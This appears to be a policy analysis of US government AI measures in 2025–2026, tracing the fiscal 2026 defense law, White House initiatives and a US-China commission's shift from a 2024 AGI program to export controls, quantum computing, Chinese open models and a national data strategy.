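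Parts of the fiscal 2026 law also address problems the Commission had ignored, including AI theft. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries, Lawfare reports. Section 1513 requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI contractors, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering with training data.

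Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. The rules aren't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and that the law excludes systems still in research or testing. The provision would therefore not require an assessment of an AGI project for most of its life, even if forty people were using an extremely dangerous system in its laboratory.

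### The White House

President Trump encouraged large AI projects but mostly left companies to pay for them. On his second day in office, in January 2025, he hosted the announcement of Stargate, in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to raise private money and invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. That is more than 16 times the top of Kuiken's range. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race and promised faster permits for data centers, which Helberg had suggested to Reuters. Neither Stargate nor the plan set up a federal program to acquire AGI. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, predicts that whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the rewards. That argument supports building a large industry with customers worldwide, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

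The Genesis Mission looks most like the Commission's proposal. Trump's order of 24 November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department was to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train AI models that help researchers make discoveries. According to the administration's website, the mission unites 15 federal agencies with companies and universities. It is a national program with a lead agency, which is more than the Commission had specified. But its purpose is to use AI for science, and a model that predicts how a new alloy will behave can be very useful without being close to AGI. The order does not mention the Commission, and the comparison to the Manhattan Project need not have come from the Commission, since the Department of Energy already traced its own history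 to that project.

Trump's remarks in late 2026 favored both competition and cooperation with China on AI. In September, AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported his view that winning the competition with China would help to deal with the risks of AI, which is close to what Kuiken had told Axios. Later that month he announced an accord with six AI developers, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Under the plan, the companies might set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). On 20 November, the day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, Trump also said that whoever won the AI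 race would win everything, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan (2026). He said of superintelligence, "It may be too super," a line that jacquesthibs used as a title. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

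## The Commission's reports of 2025 and 2026

The Commission apparently did not repeat its AGI proposal in its 2025 or 2026 annual report. None of the key recommendations it made public for 2025 mentions AGI, and its main AI proposals for 2026 concern Chinese models, chips and data. But in 2025 the Commission applied much of its reasoning for the AGI program to quantum computers.

### Export controls come first

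The Commission released its *2025 Report to Congress* on 18 November 2025, with 28 recommendations, including ten key ones. In the first, it asked Congress to consider merging the offices that run export controls and sanctions, now spread over four departments, into a single "economic statecraft entity". The new body would answer to one cabinet official or to the President, belong to the intelligence community, and have enforcement powers like those the Treasury uses for sanctions.

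Michael Kuiken and Leland Miller had worked on this idea together. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that decisions about export controls languish because mid-level officials handle them. He and Randall Schriver had already argued for strengthening the Commerce Department's controls, but after a year of hearings Kuiken concluded that "we didn't go big enough". Miller saw a conflict of interest, because the commerce secretary is supposed to promote American business abroad and an official under him who wants to block a sale is working against the department's main purpose. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that Miller, explaining to reporters why this had become the "top recommendation", said he wanted such controls to be more than "a throw in in a trade negotiation".

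The Commission's 2024 analysis of AI ended with an emphasis on export controls, so the proposal follows from it more naturally than the AGI program did.

The 2025 recommendation that bears most directly on AI is about advanced chips. The Commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology on controlled chips. It also wanted the department to replace its "presumption of denial" for some exports to China, which applicants can try to overcome, with a firmer "policy of denial". The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* also proposed moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use chips above a certain threshold only through the cloud, unless the government had prohibited their export altogether. Cloud providers would have to identify these customers and report any suspected military or espionage use.

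A year earlier, the Commission had treated Chinese companies' use of rented chips as a gap in the controls. Renting does have an advantage over selling, because a provider can cut off a customer but can't recall a chip it has sold. Still, the plan is hard to reconcile with Kuiken's warning that the United States would be at a perpetual disadvantage if China reached AGI first. Anyone who believed that would want to be very sure that no Chinese developer could train a leading model on rented American chips. The Commission left the Commerce Department to set the threshold and did not mention AGI in the recommendation.

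The second key recommendation is classified, apart from a public statement that it relates to "advanced technology competition" between the two countries. It may well have ranked second in importance, because the key list doesn't follow the order of the chapters and Miller described the first item as the top one. In the full list it belongs to a chapter on Chinese manufacturing and innovation, so it could concern AGI, but it could equally concern chips, quantum computing or biotechnology. The Commission may therefore have continued to support an AGI program in secret, although Congress would find it hard to hide the funding for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

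The Commission did not say in its letter to Congress what had become of the 2024 proposal. In the report's introduction, it listed AI and quantum computing among "over-the-horizon technologies" that could help the Chinese military. That was an odd description of AI, which was already in wide use in late 2025, but it might fit AGI.

### The same argument about quantum computers

The 2025 report's closest successor to the AGI program is "Quantum First", a national goal to achieve an advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The Commission asked for "significant funding", modern laboratories, training for researchers, and a new institute to develop quantum software.

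Here the Commission put Kuiken's argument from surprise into a formal recommendation. It presumed, "for the purposes of this recommendation", that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. It added that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences". Kuiken had said much the same about AGI. The Commission was more candid this time because it called the Chinese race a presumption, whereas Jacob Helberg had stated the race to AGI as a fact.

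The argument also works better for quantum computers. Much of the world's banking and communication relies on public key cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The first country to build one could read its rivals' messages, and officials could test whether a machine was able to do so. The advantage might not last, because governments and companies can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines. The Commission also asked Congress to fund this switch. Messages that spy agencies recorded before the switch would remain exposed, but later ones would be protected. The Commission had proposed no comparable defense against a Chinese AGI.

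Quantum First is also the more specific program. It has a deadline, three fields of application and researcher exchanges with allies, all of which the AGI recommendation lacked. It still has no budget figure or lead agency.

The Commission mentioned AI here only in parentheses, writing that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy and gain a "likely persistent advantage" in intelligence and targeting. So the commissioners still believed that a lead in AI could last, but they were no longer asking, at least publicly, for a crash program to secure it.

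The Commission also proposed long government contracts again, this time for biotechnology. It wanted federal agencies to make binding multiyear commitments to buy products made from biological materials. Such contracts suit these products better than AGI, since many of the products already exist and an agency can say how much it needs.

### Models, chips and data in 2026

The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* came out on 18 November 2026. One of its ten chapters covers data, and another is the first part of "Silicon to Sovereignty", a study of China's efforts to control the AI stack, the layers an AI product depends on, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The Commission began preparing Congress for this subject in June, when it published a glossary it announced as *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack*.

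Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news story from the day of the release, summarizes the report's recommendations on AI and related technology:

- Anyone using Chinese open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization for designated uses, such as critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. The Commission also wanted more disclosure of where models come from.
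- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take up manufacturing and AI capacity that the United States needed. This would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips together.
- An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages data and recognizes it as an asset. People would have to opt in to the use of their personal data, and data brokers could not send sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with the person's consent.

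The story does not mention AGI, superintelligence or people losing control of AI. It is short, and the report's chapters may discuss them. But a story with AI in its headline would probably have mentioned a second call for a Manhattan Project.

The proposal on open-weight models included the kind of testing that the AGI recommendation had lacked, but it applied to Chinese systems and covered data and cybersecurity risks. In a report published two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, which helps explain why the Commission also wanted disclosure. The committees also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave, which would limit what an independent assessment could establish.

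Like the DX rating the Commission wanted for AI in 2024, the chip proposal would put American needs ahead of other customers' when supplies are short. But the certificate, unlike the rating, could affect chips made in Taiwan, because it applies to the exporter, wherever its chips are made. The certificate would be hard to verify. When wafers are scarce, almost any sale to China displaces another customer, and the exporter would have to show that this customer was not one the United States needed to supply.

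### Kuiken's case for data

By August 2026 Kuiken was the Commission's vice chair and had a different priority. He told Reuters that the Commission's most important recommendation was for a national data strategy and a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on Guancha, a Shanghai news site unfriendly to the Commission, relays his remarks in Chinese. The idea appeared in the final report three months later as the American Data Initiative. Radio Free Asia counts ten key recommendations among the 30 but doesn't give the initiative's rank, so Kuiken's remark is the only evidence that it came first.

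He was speaking on the day the Commission released a staff brief, *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). China made data an official "factor of production" in 2020, alongside factors like land and labor, and has since tried to get companies to value, trade and use it. According to Guancha, the brief argues that American AI companies have nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China is collecting data from factories, businesses and the physical world that can't be copied from web pages. Such data is valuable for training self-driving cars and robots. China's many industrial robots could therefore give it an advantage in both military and commercial robot software.

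This view of the competition is quite different from the one behind the AGI program. A country builds up industrial data gradually, by running factories, and there is no finish line. In March, Luong had concluded that Chinese manufacturers can deploy open models and collect more data without the best chips, because these models need less computing power to run. She warned that controls on training compute might fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI.

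There are reasons to be careful with the data argument. The shortage of web text had not visibly slowed American developers by late 2026. Some of China's enthusiasm for data also has more to do with debt than with AI. In its press release for the brief, the Commission cites a 2024 finding that local governments' financing companies were recording data as an asset and pledging it as collateral, although its value was hard to establish. The proposed remedy also doesn't match the problem well. If China's advantage comes from its factories, better management of federal data will do little to offset it. Stricter consent rules, whatever their merits for privacy, would give American developers less personal data.

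Kuiken led a delegation to China in late July 2026, the Commission's first visit in seven years. He complained of a cold reception and of meetings that the Chinese side would not arrange. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator, so candid talks between its members and technology executives would carry risks for little gain. The visit therefore gave the delegation little chance to learn what Chinese laboratories were doing "behind the curtain", as Kuiken had put it. In September, according to the Commission's list of appearances, he discussed China's rapid building of AI infrastructure and areas where the United States kept key advantages.

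### Three years compared

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading recommendation | A program to acquire AGI | A single agency for export controls and sanctions | A national data strategy, according to Kuiken in August |
| AGI | Defined and made a national goal | Absent from the public key recommendations | Absent from Radio Free Asia's summary |
| AI inputs stressed | Compute, cloud services and data centers | Advanced chips and access to them through the cloud | Data, chips and open models |
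| Main requests to Congress on AI | Funding, multiyear contracts and a DX rating | Chip tracking, renting instead of selling, stricter licensing | Checks on Chinese models, certificates for chip exports, a data initiative |

### Why the AGI program left the list

Miller explained why the Commission put economic statecraft first, and Kuiken explained why data mattered. But no commissioner seems to have said publicly why the AGI program disappeared, so the possible reasons are inferences.

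Turnover among the commissioners is the least convincing explanation. Helberg and Robin Cleveland, the chairman in 2024, had left before the 2025 report, but Kuiken and Cliff Sims, who had worked on the AGI idea with Helberg, were still there. The Commission chose Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair for 2026, according to its *Commission Members* page, and both had defended the proposal in public.

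Congress's failure to act on the proposal may have discouraged the commissioners. But Kuiken's frustration over export controls had led him to ask for something bigger, and he could have done the same with AGI. Senator Rounds's bill for an AGI committee was also already before the Senate when the Commission finished its 2025 report, so Congress was not ignoring the subject.

The Commission also changes its subjects every year. None of its six hearings in 2025 was mainly about AI, and commissioners visited companies and universities in southern California to learn about quantum technology. That probably explains part of the shift in 2025, but it can't explain 2026, when the Commission devoted a chapter to AI.

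Private investment explains both years better. The Commission justified federal loans for biotechnology by pointing to a "financing shortage", but AI had no such shortage, since a few American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Kuiken also told ChinaTalk that the Commission looks for problems that "aren't making headlines yet", and AGI was making plenty of headlines by the end of 2025. His comment that the Commission had been ahead of the curve suggests that he hadn't changed his mind about AGI.

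Chinese open models probably mattered too, mainly in 2026. When a Chinese company publishes a model nearly as good as the best American ones, being first is worth less, and the Chinese software that American companies already run is a more immediate problem for Congress. Luong's paper shows that Commission staff were thinking this way by March. But she also reproduced the Commission's 2024 definition of AGI without rejecting it, and the "Part One" in the title of the 2026 chapter suggests that the Commission has more to say about AI.
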